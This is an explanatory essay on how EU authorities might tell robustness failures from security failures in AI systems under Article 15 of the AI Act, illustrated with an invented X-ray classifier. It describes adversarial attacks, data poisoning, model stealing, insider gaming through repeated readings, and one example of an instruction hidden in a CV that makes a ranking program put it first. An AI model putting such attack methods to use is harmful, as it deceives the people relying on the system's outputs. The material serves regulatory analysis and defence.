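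The frequency explanation has limits, because training on noise that matches a perturbation's frequencies can fail to make a network robust to that perturbation. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) later found a similar pattern across many network designs, all adversarially trained. The designs that did better under attack also tended to do better on the heaviest corruptions, except for contrast. This can help a developer choose between designs, but the comparison includes no ordinarily trained networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training helped.

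### Artificial changes and real shifts

A harder question is whether a classifier that copes with artificial noise and blur will also cope with images from a new source. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* tested this in 2020 with 204 ImageNet models. The researchers first had to separate robustness from general accuracy, because a better classifier usually does better everywhere. They used two measures, where P is again the original population and Q the new one:

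effective robustness = accuracy on Q − the accuracy on Q that ordinary models with the same accuracy on P usually have

relative robustness = accuracy on Q with the special training − accuracy on Q without it

Suppose that ordinary X-ray classifiers with 94% accuracy at their original hospitals usually score 81% at a new one, and those with 90% usually score 74% (all figures are invented). A company retrains a typical 94% classifier on noisy images, and the new version scores 90% at the original hospital and 78% at the new one. Its effective robustness is 78 − 74 = +4 points, because it does better at the new hospital than ordinary classifiers with 90% accuracy usually do. Its relative robustness is 78 − 81 = −3 points, because it does worse there than the classifier did before retraining, so patients there would be better off with the old version. A useful method needs a positive result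 on both measures.

One of the shifts was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. Among the 78 ordinary models, ImageNet accuracy predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy almost exactly, along a straight line. Among the other models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated only weakly with effective robustness to artificial corruptions (0.24) and hardly at all with effective robustness to attacks (−0.05).

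Training on much more data was the main thing that helped, but it helped only a little. In the best case, it reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One model trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

Adversarial training did better on video. For each video, the researchers tested a model on the frame it handled worst among neighbouring, similar-looking frames. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. Their relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points for one common type of network, so ordinarily trained versions still gave more right answers on average.

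#### A partial reply

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, objected that artificial changes can help with real shifts, and collected new test sets to show it. One has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. They reported the error rate on ordinary photographs, the error rate on renditions and the gap between them, here for one type of network:

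| Training | Error on photographs | Error on renditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| With speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 54.0 |
| Adversarial | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |

DeepAugment and AugMix distort training images in many ways, and together they cut the error on renditions by more than 10 points with almost no increase in error on photographs. Adversarial training has the most errors on both kinds of image, but it would look like the most robust choice under ISO's performance-drop rule because its gap between the two is the smallest of the four.

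Every method that had helped with artificial corruptions also helped on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. But the same approach failed on photographs of shopfronts. A network trained on North American shops made errors on 27.2% of new images from the same region, 28.6% of images from an older camera and 56.7% of images from France. AugMix reduced the error rate on the French images only to 55.4%, and speckle noise raised it to 57.4%.

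The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The 2020 study of 204 models also covered the renditions, where DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained network had positive results on both measures, with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Training on artificial changes seems to help when the real shift alters texture or sharpness, as in paintings or blurred images. It helps little when the content of the pictures changes, as with French architecture. A new hospital may bring both kinds of change, since its scanner may produce softer images and its patients may have different diseases.

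#### Newer results

More recent studies have refined these findings. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within the same network design. Pre-training, especially on more data, significantly improved natural robustness.

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) studied classifiers that learn a misleading clue. In one set-up, the clue matched the right answer in 95% of the training examples, but the test data were balanced, so accuracy fell. An X-ray classifier that relies on the label printed by a portable machine would have the same problem. Earlier work had found that adversarial training makes classifiers less robust to such shifts. The 2026 study found that adversarial perturbations can also make them more robust, but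 only under specific conditions. A company therefore can't assume that adversarial training will either help or do harm at a new hospital.

### Attacks on shifted data

A hospital with a new scanner may also have an intruder. The relevant measure then combines a worst case with a change of population:

attacked loss on Q = mean of [maximum of L(f(x + δ), y), over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε], over pairs (x, y) drawn from Q

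Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, measured this for 706 models, nearly all adversarially trained. They used 23 changes of population, including artificial corruptions and newly collected images. They also tried six attacks that the models had not met in training, this time on images from the original population. The average loss of accuracy under attack, in percentage points, was:

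| Models | Familiar attack, new population | New attack, original population |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on the largest change to a pixel value | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total (straight-line) change | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, limit on the largest change to a pixel value | 27 | 22 |

The model that ranked first on CIFAR-10 got 70.7% of ordinary images right under attack, but only 44.4% on new populations and 35.8% under new attacks. Better models generally lost more points but still scored higher than weaker ones.

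For most changes of population, a model's accuracy under attack on the original images predicted its accuracy under attack on the new ones very well. This is useful for ranking models, but if the trend continued in a straight line, even a model that resisted every attack on the original images would correctly classify only 66% of shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% of shifted ImageNet images under attack. That is a long extrapolation, because no existing model comes close to resisting every attack. A new training method could also break the trend, and the researchers identified a few that might.

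Models that resisted one attack did not always resist another. Those that withstood small pixel changes also tended to withstand slightly larger ones and attacks that altered the colours. On CIFAR-10, however, they were hardly more likely to withstand an attack that moved pixels slightly sideways. The label "adversarial robustness" can therefore be as misleading as "robustness to natural perturbations" if a test report doesn't name the attack.

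The benchmark also included two leading methods for handling common corruptions, CARD-Deck and PLAT. Without an attack, they scored 83.5% and 80.3% on changed populations, better than nearly all of the adversarially trained models. They scored 1.0% and 0.1% under attack, even on ordinary images. A company could therefore truthfully report strong results on noise, weather and newly collected photographs for a classifier that an attacker can fool almost every time.

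Some defences against attacks fail when the images are also noisy. The accuracy of one method, HAT, under attack fell by 46 points when Gaussian noise was added to the images, compared with an average loss of 9 points. Testing attacks and noise separately would not have shown this loss. If both can occur together in a hospital, the company should test them together.

### Does resistance to attacks have to cost accuracy?

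Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks in these experiments by 9 to 11 points on clean images. Yin and colleagues' results suggest one reason. They trained networks on ImageNet images stripped of everything but the finest detail, and the networks still classified more than half of the test images correctly, using patterns almost invisible to people. Such patterns are useful on clean images but easy to disturb, so a network that learns to ignore them loses some accuracy.

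An invented example shows how this creates a trade-off. Half of a clinic's patients have pneumonia, and each X-ray contains two independent clues. A visible shadow indicates the right diagnosis 90% of the time, and no small change can alter it. A faint texture indicates the right diagnosis 98% of the time, but an attacker can reverse the texture with a change smaller than ε.

| Rule | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
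|---|---|---|
| Follow the texture | 98% | 0% |
| Report pneumonia only if both clues indicate it | 94% | 45% |
| Follow the shadow | 90% | 90% |

With only these clues, any rule that scores above 90% on clean images must use the texture, which an attacker can exploit. This clinic therefore cannot avoid the trade-off. But if someone found a way to read the shadow correctly 97% of the time, resisting attacks would lower accuracy on clean images by only one percentage point.

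Researchers disagree about which of these situations real classifiers are in. Li and colleagues, citing Tsipras et al., write that robustness usually falls as accuracy rises. Other theorists have proved, for certain distributions, that a classifier's ordinary errors limit how robust it can be, so fewer errors would allow more robustness. Gilmer et al. point out that both can be true if today's classifiers are still far from that limit. They also note that such proofs typically concern simple artificial distributions, because a proof needs an exact description of the data. Nobody has such a description for photographs or X-rays, so these proofs can't settle the question for those images.

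Results from actual models suggest that much of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training is avoidable. Yin and colleagues' network, a Wide ResNet-28-10, had 96.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, a loss of 9 points. Li and colleagues list later versions of the same design, trained with better methods. One reached 93.6% on clean images and 64.7% under attack, and another 92.4% and 67.3%. Their losses in clean accuracy, compared with Yin and colleagues' ordinarily trained network, were about 3 and 4 points. But the version with higher clean accuracy was less resistant to attack, so developers still had to choose between clean accuracy and robustness.

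People also easily recognise a picture after a change too small for them to notice. This suggests that the task itself does not require a large trade-off, though it doesn't show how to avoid one. Companies today still face a trade-off, and its size depends on the training method, the data and the attack.

### Beyond image classifiers

CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text, is unusually robust to distribution shifts. According to *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), earlier research traced this mainly to the diversity of its training data. This fits the finding that more varied data help with real shifts when other methods do not. CLIP's robustness to these shifts doesn't mean that it resists adversarial attacks.

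Belinkov and Bisk compared artificial word substitutions in text with natural ones and found little transfer of robustness between them, according to the 2020 study of 204 image models. This agrees with the image results, but it predates today's large language models. Applying the image results to a chatbot would be a guess, particularly because someone attacking a chatbot doesn't need to keep the change small.

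### When one test can replace another

Testing a classifier in noise takes little effort and can sometimes warn that a defence against attacks doesn't work. Gilmer et al. tried several published defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective against attacks, and none of them improved accuracy in bell-curve noise either. If a company claims to have made its classifier resistant to attacks but its errors in noise have not changed, an assessor has good reason to look more closely. The warning can be false, as it was for the MNIST network. A good result in noise is also no reason to skip the attack, as the networks trained on noise show.

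Testing only against attacks is also risky. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes adversarial robustness as a possible proxy for robustness to some common corruptions, but the results for fog and contrast suggest that it isn't a proxy for all of them. An assessor who knows that the only problem with a hospital's images is fine grain might accept the attack test as supporting evidence, but would still need to check how many clean and grainy images the classifier gets right.

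Artificial changes can replace real data when they reproduce the same physical effect, as with blur, but they can't replace images of a new hospital's patients. Li and colleagues found that, for two changes of population, the rate at which pairs of adversarially trained models agreed on attacked images followed almost the same kind of straight line as their accuracy. In principle, a company could use this to estimate accuracy under attack on the new hospital's images without paying doctors to label them. It would still need the images, and before relying on the method for X-rays, it would need to check it on some with known diagnoses.

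Two versions of the same test can give very different results. Gilmer et al. trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise and tested it on the heaviest noise in a standard benchmark. The network classified 57% of images correctly when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the benchmark's published files, which had been JPEG-compressed after the same kind of noise was added. People could hardly see the difference. A company whose X-ray program receives compressed files should therefore add the noise and then compress the images as the hospital does before testing.

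## How is an authority meant to tell a robustness failure from a security failure?

An authority has to find out whether somebody tried to cause the failure. Article 15(4) of the AI Act covers errors and faults, and Article 15(5) covers attacks, but the Act contains no procedure for telling them apart, so the authority has to build a test from the wording of Article 15(5). It then has to look for evidence of what happened before the classifier produced its output, because a missed case of pneumonia looks the same whether image grain or an attacker caused it.

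### The four elements of an attack

The text of Article 15(5) on the European Commission's website has four elements: (1) an attempt (2) by an unauthorised third party (3) to alter a system's use, outputs or performance (4) by exploiting its vulnerabilities. On a literal reading, a failure is a security failure only if all four are present.

Article 15(5) covers attempts, which people make on purpose, so accidents such as low-dose grain fall outside it. An attempt need not succeed, and CEN-CENELEC likewise defines an attack in its draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, as an attempt to damage, steal or misuse an asset. A successful attack does not prove that the company broke the law, because Article 15(5) requires only solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. The authority has to decide what kind of failure occurred, and then separately whether the company had done enough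 to prevent it.

The words "unauthorised third parties" are harder to apply. A third party is normally someone other than the system's provider and the hospital that uses it. A stranger who breaks into the hospital's image archive clearly qualifies. A security tester hired by the hospital is a third party, but an authorised one. A radiologist with a valid login who falsifies an image has permission to open the file but not to change it. Article 15(5) may cover the radiologist, but only if "unauthorised" describes the act rather than the person, and only if an employee can be a third party at all.

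The attempt must also aim to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. Suppose a clerk changes the date on an X-ray to hide a late appointment, and the editing program compresses the image again, which happens to change the diagnosis. The clerk acted deliberately and without permission but wasn't trying to influence the classifier, so this falls outside the literal test. Copying the model also falls outside it, because copying doesn't alter the outputs. But the last part of Article 15(5) lists confidentiality attacks among the problems that providers must address where appropriate, so the list covers more than the paragraph's opening sentence does.

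The Act does not define a vulnerability. Nolte and colleagues start from CVE, a US catalogue of security flaws, which defines one as a weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. Recital 76, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes weaknesses in the ordinary computer infrastructure under an AI system. But some deceptions exploit no weakness in the system. If a patient who wants sick leave sends a friend with pneumonia to the X-ray appointment, the classifier reads the friend's lungs correctly. The weakness is in the hospital's identity check, which is probably not part of the AI system.

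When an element is missing, somebody usually still has a duty:

| What happened | What is missing | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| A technician sets too low a dose by mistake | An attempt | The provider, under Article 15(4), and the hospital if it ignored the instructions |
| A hired tester fools the classifier | A lack of authorisation | The provider, which now knows of the weakness and must manage the risk |
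| The hospital knowingly uses an adults-only program on children | A third party | The hospital, under Article 26, although the provider must consider foreseeable misuse under Article 9 |
| An employee with a valid login falsifies an image | Possibly a third party | The hospital, which controls access, and the provider under Article 9 or Article 15(5) |
| A thief copies the model | An aim to alter the outputs | The provider, because Article 15(5) lists confidentiality attacks |

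Insiders also fit poorly into this scheme because Article 15(4) mentions technical and organisational measures, but Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions. The best protection against a dishonest employee is often organisational, such as a rule that two people must approve any edit. Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 26(1) partly fills this gap because it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to take both kinds of measure to follow the instructions.

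They also suggest that the wording on robustness is stricter than the wording on cybersecurity because errors and faults are mainly within the provider's control, whereas attacks are less so. By that reasoning, a dishonest radiologist belongs under cybersecurity, because the company that makes the program has no more control over hospital staff than over hackers.

### The conflict with the Cybersecurity Act

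Nolte and colleagues object that the AI Act "artificially splits" the concept of cybersecurity, which EU law had already defined. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines it as the activities necessary to protect network and information systems, their users and other affected people from cyber threats. A cyber threat is any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt them, which includes disk failures as well as hacking. Certification under Article 51 of that law aims, among other things, to protect data from accidental loss and alteration.

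If a high-risk system has a certificate or statement of conformity under a Cybersecurity Act scheme, Article 42(2) of the AI Act requires authorities to presume that the system meets the Article 15 cybersecurity requirements that the certificate or statement covers. Nolte and colleagues take this to suggest that the broad definition also applies in the AI Act. A faulty X-ray detector could then be a cybersecurity problem, and Articles 15(4) and 15(5) would largely overlap.

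The objection is right about the terminology, but its practical effect is smaller than it first appears. Let C be everything that a certificate covers, and S the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The presumption extends only to what they have in common:

presumption = C ∩ S

Suppose a certificate covers recovering accidentally corrupted files, protecting passwords and detecting altered training data. Only the last two count towards Article 15(5). File recovery enlarges C but not S, so it gives the company no presumption of robustness. The certificate doesn't cover crafted X-rays, so the company would have to show by other means that its program can cope with them. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a footnote.

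A serious conflict would arise only if a court used the Cybersecurity Act's definition to decide what S contains. That seems unlikely, since Article 15(5) describes the threat in its own words, as attempts by unauthorised third parties. The definition may also change, because the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), a proposal dated 20 January, would repeal and replace the 2019 law. If lawmakers adopt it, the strength of the objection will depend on the new wording.

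A broad definition of "cybersecurity incident" can still mislead an investigator. CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft defines one as an event that compromises, or could compromise, confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition doesn't mention intent, and the draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". A worn detector that spoils part of an image could therefore cause a "cybersecurity incident" without any attack. An authority that finds this label in a hospital's records should not take it as evidence that somebody was to blame.

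### Would the weakness vanish without the AI?

Even when somebody has attacked a system, the weakness they used may have nothing to do with AI. This matters because the last part of Article 15(5) requires particular measures against AI-specific vulnerabilities, and prEN 18282 covers only those vulnerabilities.

Nolte and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which the AI model is replaced with a non-AI model, one that follows rules written by human experts and infers nothing itself. If the vulnerability disappears, it is AI-specific.

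The test gives clear answers for a stolen password and for poisoned training data. The password would open the archive whatever program read the images, so that weakness is ordinary. Hand-written rules need no training data, so replacing the model with them would remove the weakness to poisoning.

Crafted images are less straightforward. Suppose the replacement program reports pneumonia whenever the average brightness of one region of the lung exceeds 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1. An intruder could no longer use a faint pattern computed from the classifier's inner workings. But if the region's average brightness is 0.59, the intruder can add 0.02 to every pixel there:

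0.59 + 0.02 = 0.61

An alteration of only 2% of the full range changes the diagnosis. The weakness to complicated patterns is gone, but a weakness to small changes remains for patients near the limit. The test result therefore depends on how broadly the investigator describes the vulnerability and which rules the hypothetical replacement uses.

Model stealing is also awkward. An attacker can reconstruct simple hand-written rules by submitting many images and studying the answers, so this vulnerability may survive the replacement. Yet Article 15(5) lists confidentiality attacks as AI-specific. (An attack that reveals whose records were in the training data does pass the test, because the replacement has no training data.)

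The thought experiment can't separate robustness from security. A classifier that has learned to associate a portable machine's label with pneumonia will give false alarms without any attacker, and those would also disappear if hand-written rules replaced the classifier. The thought experiment is most useful after the authority has found an attempted attack and needs to know whether the company should have followed the AI-specific standard or ordinary security practice.

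### What depends on the answer

The cause of a failure affects some legal consequences much more than others:

| Consequence | Does the cause matter? |
|---|---|
| Presumption of conformity from a security certificate or declaration | Yes, because it covers only cybersecurity |
| Serious-incident report under Article 73 of the AI Act | No, because the duty depends on the harm |
| Report of an exploited vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, because it requires evidence of a malicious actor |
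| Corrective action | Little for whether the company must act, but a lot for what it must repair |
| Responsible authority | Usually no |

#### Presumptions

The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, added the shortcut through the Cyber Resilience Act to Article 42. Lawmakers explain in recital 19 that the rule already existed in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act and that they repeated it to make it more visible. Companies that read only the AI Act might otherwise have missed it.

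The shortcut will become easier to use as standards appear. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first standard came out on 18 November 2026 and that more than 30 are in preparation. That standard sets general principles for many kinds of product, and later ones will add detailed requirements for particular products. A declaration based only on general principles may contain little about crafted inputs, and would then not cover that part of Article 15(5).

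#### Reports

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on sale. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. The provider must report once it has established a causal link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, but it doesn't need to know whether the cause was an accident or an attack. It usually has up to 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, and less time for deaths and some other cases.

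The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) instead requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, a duty that has applied since 11 September 2026. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also report severe incidents affecting a product's security. This second duty depends less on intent, because the underlying definition of an incident covers any event that compromises data or services.

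Suppose a company sells installable software that ranks job applicants, and an applicant hides an instruction in a CV that makes the program rank that CV first. The company may have to report an exploited vulnerability within 24 hours, even if nobody has suffered serious harm. If the program instead ranks women lower because the mix of applicants has changed, the company has no exploited vulnerability to report. But this may be a serious incident under the AI Act, because the ranking could breach discrimination law. The AI Act's rules for such a program don't start until December 2027, so until then the security report is the more immediate duty.

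The reports also go to different places. Those under the Cyber Resilience Act go to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). The European Union (2026) has set conditions under which the CSIRT that first receives a report may, on cybersecurity grounds, delay sharing it with CSIRTs in other countries. An authority investigating a wrong ranking elsewhere in the EU might therefore not learn immediately that attackers were already using the same weakness.

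The X-ray classifier is a simpler case. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, and Article 73 limits AI Act reports about them to breaches of fundamental rights. If a patient dies after a missed diagnosis, the company's main reporting duty comes from medical device law. That law also covers malfunctions whatever their cause, so labelling the failure "robustness" or "security" hardly affects the report.

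#### Corrective action and authorities

A provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, no matter which paragraph the system breaches. Article 82 also lets an authority require action against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The authority can therefore stop the use of a dangerous X-ray program before anyone knows why it failed.

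The repair depends on the cause. Retraining the classifier on grainy, low-dose scans won't remove an intruder from the hospital's archive, and changing passwords won't help the classifier read those scans. Mislabelling the failure could leave the real problem in place while everyone believes the company has solved it.

The responsible authority depends mainly on the type of system. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, and for medical devices the authority is normally the one that already deals with devices. The European Union's Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model when one company or corporate group developed both. There are exceptions, especially where a sector has its own supervisor. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system under the Office's control, the Office has up to four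 months to say whether it will.

For a high-risk AI system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act authorities supervise compliance with both laws. This should reduce disputes over who investigates, although the CSIRT may hold technical evidence that those authorities need.

### What evidence could settle it?

A wrong output is very weak evidence of an attack, because classifiers make many honest mistakes. Suppose the X-ray program reads 100,000 images in a year and gets 6,000 wrong without any interference. An intruder tampers with three more, and the program misreads all three (these figures are invented). Then:

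share of wrong answers caused by tampering = 3 / 6,003 ≈ 0.05%

An attack detector helps less than its accuracy might suggest. If it flags 95% of tampered images and only 1% of the others, then among the wrong answers:

tampered and flagged: 0.95 × 3 = 2.85

not tampered but flagged: 0.01 × 6,000 = 60

share of flagged errors caused by tampering: 2.85 / 62.85 ≈ 4.5%

More than 95% of the flagged mistakes would still be innocent, so a flag is a good reason to investigate but weak grounds for accusing anyone.

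Detection systems are also prone to flag distribution shift as an attack. CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft says detection can be based on monitoring, system behaviour, characteristics of the data or deviations from expected operation. A new scanner can change all of these, so the number of flags might jump on the day the hospital installs it, even though nobody has tampered with an image.

#### Logs

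Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. prEN 18229-1, the draft standard on how to do this, was sent out for comment by CEN-CENELEC on 28 May 2026, and publication is forecast for May 2027. The events it covers include changes in sensor readings, accuracy, security status and the quality and integrity of data. For the X-ray program, such a log could show that the error rate rose when a detector began to fail, or that someone switched off a security check an hour before a wrong diagnosis.

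The draft explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was working. An authority or provider should be able to verify that the system matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose. This check would help reveal a replaced model or an unsupported scanner. It would not expose a crafted image, because the attack can succeed on the correct version of the classifier with an ordinary-looking X-ray from the correct scanner.

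Another gap is that the draft's contents list has a section on recording input data only under remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces). A provider of another system could still choose to log inputs, and a hospital normally keeps its X-rays, but the archived file may differ from the one the classifier received.

A digital fingerprint would help here. This is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one pixel does. If the scanner recorded the fingerprint of every image and the classifier computed it again on receipt, a mismatch would prove that the file had changed on the way. The mismatch would not prove who changed the file or why, because automatic compression also alters the code. The check would also miss an attack that took place before the scanner made the file.

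Logs may also be deleted before they are needed. The Act requires them to be kept for at least six months, but poisoned training data may not cause a noticeable mistake until much later. Where a possible harm is irreversible, the draft standard would require logs to be kept longer, until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The logs also need protection, since an intruder who can alter an X-ray may be able to delete the record of the change.

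#### Repeat tests

Investigators can also rerun the classifier, but they need the version that made the mistake. Article 73 helps by requiring the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

If the investigators have both the original image and the one the classifier misread, they can test whether random changes of the same size also alter the diagnosis. If none of 10,000 random changes does, then at 95% confidence the true failure rate for such changes is below about 3 in 10,000, so the change that caused the misreading looks designed.

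However, the investigators chose this image because the classifier had failed on it. If the hospital processes 100,000 images a year and ordinary noise changes the diagnosis in 0.03% of them, noise will cause 30 such mistakes a year without an attacker. The test is more convincing if the same pattern changes the diagnosis on other patients' images, or if it closely matches the output of a known attack program.

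A second X-ray could show whether the scanner caused the problem, but it would expose the patient to more radiation. A hospital can instead scan a phantom, an object that imitates the body. If images of the phantom are also faulty, the scanner is the likely cause. If they are normal, the investigators still can't tell a single burst of noise from tampering.

### How official guidance draws the line

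Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published separate non-binding guides to robustness and cybersecurity, both dated 10 December 2025. In the cybersecurity guide, AESIA (2025) interprets "unauthorised third parties" broadly to include people inside an organisation who act outside their proper functions, and says that users can carry out attacks whether they are "legitimate or not". Its example is a legitimate user who extracts questions that earlier users asked the system.

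AESIA also recommends that the provider decide what is authorised by listing everyone who interacts with the system, the assets they can reach and the permissions each role needs. An authority could then compare what a person did with the permissions for that role, which gives it something more definite to check than the person's motives. If a radiographer may choose the exposure but not edit the finished file, an edit is unauthorised even though the radiographer had a valid login.

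The two guides do not always separate robustness from cybersecurity by cause. The cybersecurity guide describes feedback loops as a fundamental cybersecurity concept, although they can develop without an attacker and Article 15 covers them in its robustness paragraph. In the robustness guide, AESIA (2025) asks providers to consider foreseeable misuse among the robustness properties and mentions resilience to attacks in its advice on backup plans. A developer who used the guides as a legal classification could therefore put the same misuse in both the robustness and cybersecurity files.

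AESIA's guides are more useful for collecting evidence. The robustness guide recommends that providers give the organisations using their systems a way to observe and report several kinds of deterioration, including possible attacks, disturbances to the data and outputs outside the normal range. A hospital can then report a strange diagnosis without first deciding whether it was caused by an attack. The aim is to help the provider reproduce the problem and fix it. The guide also recommends recording the cause of each problem and tracing where data came from. AESIA has further guides on monitoring after sale and on serious incidents.

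The Joint Research Centre's 2023 report on cybersecurity in the AI Act deals mainly with prevention. It focuses on the whole AI system rather than the model alone and treats a security risk assessment as necessary for compliance. Nolte and colleagues cite it for the point that a system also includes parts such as sensors, databases and user interfaces. This helps an investigator decide where to look. However, the report can't settle who counts as an unauthorised third party, because it appeared before lawmakers agreed the final wording of Article 15.

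Under Article 96(1)(a), the Commission must also write guidelines on applying Article 15. They would be the natural place to explain how far "third parties" includes insiders. A few examples of borderline incidents would probably help authorities more than another general definition.

### Five cases

Applied to the X-ray classifier, the four elements and the available evidence lead to these verdicts:

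| Case | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A noisy scan | Robustness | Nobody tried to change the diagnosis |
| A new scanner | Robustness | The hospital changed its equipment for ordinary reasons |
| A crafted image | Security if there is evidence of tampering, otherwise undecided | The law is clear, but the image may not reveal its history |
| Poisoned training data | Undecided on the files alone | An export error can leave the same files as sabotage |
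| A clinician who games the system | Undecided in law | An authorised user may not be an "unauthorised third party" |

#### A noisy scan

A radiographer uses a low dose to protect a young patient, and the resulting grain hides the pneumonia. The radiographer chose the dose deliberately but was not trying to alter the program's answer, so this is a robustness failure. The exposure settings stored with the image should confirm the explanation. The authority would then examine whether the company had tested the program at such doses and whether its instructions gave a minimum dose.

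An attacker could imitate grain, but the authority shouldn't treat every noisy image as suspicious. Without some sign of interference, such as a mismatch between files or an unexplained login, the grain is much more likely to have an ordinary cause.

#### A new scanner

A hospital installs a new scanner, and the classifier's accuracy falls from 94% to 81% on the same day. The errors affect patients throughout the hospital and continue until an engineer adjusts the images. This is also a robustness failure, because buying a scanner is not an attempt to manipulate the classifier. Whether the company or the hospital is more responsible depends partly on the company's instructions.

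It would instead be a security failure if an intruder had altered the scanner's settings. Accuracy might fall by the same amount either way, so the authority should check the configuration records before closing the case. If they show only the manufacturer's normal installation, the authority has no good reason to look for an attacker.

#### A crafted image

The classifier reports that a patient with pneumonia is healthy. The file it received doesn't match the fingerprint recorded by the scanner, and the two images differ by a faint pattern. Adding the pattern to other patients' X-rays also changes their diagnoses, whereas thousands of random changes of the same size do not. Nobody at the hospital had permission to edit images between the scanner and the classifier.

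This is a security failure even if the authority never identifies the culprit. All four elements are present: the pattern points to a deliberate attempt, nobody authorised it, it changed the output, and it exploited a weakness in the classifier. The company may still have complied with Article 15(5) if its defences were appropriate.

Now suppose that only the misread image survives, and it contains slight irregularities that could come from an attack, the scanner or file compression. The authority then can't tell which kind of failure occurred, and should say so. Calling it a robustness failure by default would mean finding, without evidence, that nobody had interfered.

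#### Poisoned training data

In the earlier example, 200 training images show a metal marker and wrongly carry the label "healthy". If an intruder changed the labels, this is data poisoning, which Article 15(5) names, but if a clerk made a mistake when exporting the records, it is an error.

The link between the marker and the wrong labels looks suspicious but doesn't prove intent. Perhaps only one clinic used that marker, and the clerk made the mistake when exporting that clinic's records. The authority would need to know whether the clinic's other images also had wrong labels. If only the images with the marker did, sabotage becomes more likely, though there may still be an innocent explanation.

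Records of who changed the labels, when and with what permission could settle the case. Without them, the case will stay undecided, and logs from the classifier's later use are unlikely to help because the damage occurred during training. Either way, the company must correct the data, retrain the classifier and look for affected patients. It may also have breached the data governance rules by failing to notice the bad labels.

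#### A clinician who games the system

A clinic earns more for patients with pneumonia. One of its clinicians submits the same X-ray at 20 permitted contrast settings and keeps the result that reports the disease. Suppose each setting has a 5% chance of a false report and the chances are independent, which is a simplification. Then:

chance of at least one false report = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The evidence here is unusually good, because an innocent explanation is hard to find if the log shows 20 attempts on one image and the clinician repeatedly keeps only the favourable result. The clinician also tried to alter an output and used a weakness in the system. But the clinician had permission to use the program and change the contrast, and worked for the clinic that operates it.

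This falls outside Article 15(5) if "third party" has its ordinary meaning. The clinic would have to stop the misuse under Article 26, and the company should have considered it under Article 9 if it was reasonably foreseeable. AESIA's broader interpretation could bring the clinician inside Article 15(5), because diagnosing patients for profit is not a proper function of the job. That interpretation protects better against insiders, but it stretches the wording and is not binding, so the case stays undecided until the Commission or a court clarifies the term.

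The answer would be easier if the clinician had used a colleague's password to edit the image file, because the act would be clearly unauthorised, although it would still be arguable whether an employee is a third party. It would also be easier if the clinic's management had ordered the scheme, because the organisation using the system would then be responsible, and it would be very hard to call that organisation an unauthorised third party. In all of these versions, the company could make the scheme less profitable by limiting repeated readings and showing every earlier result to the doctor who makes the final diagnosis.
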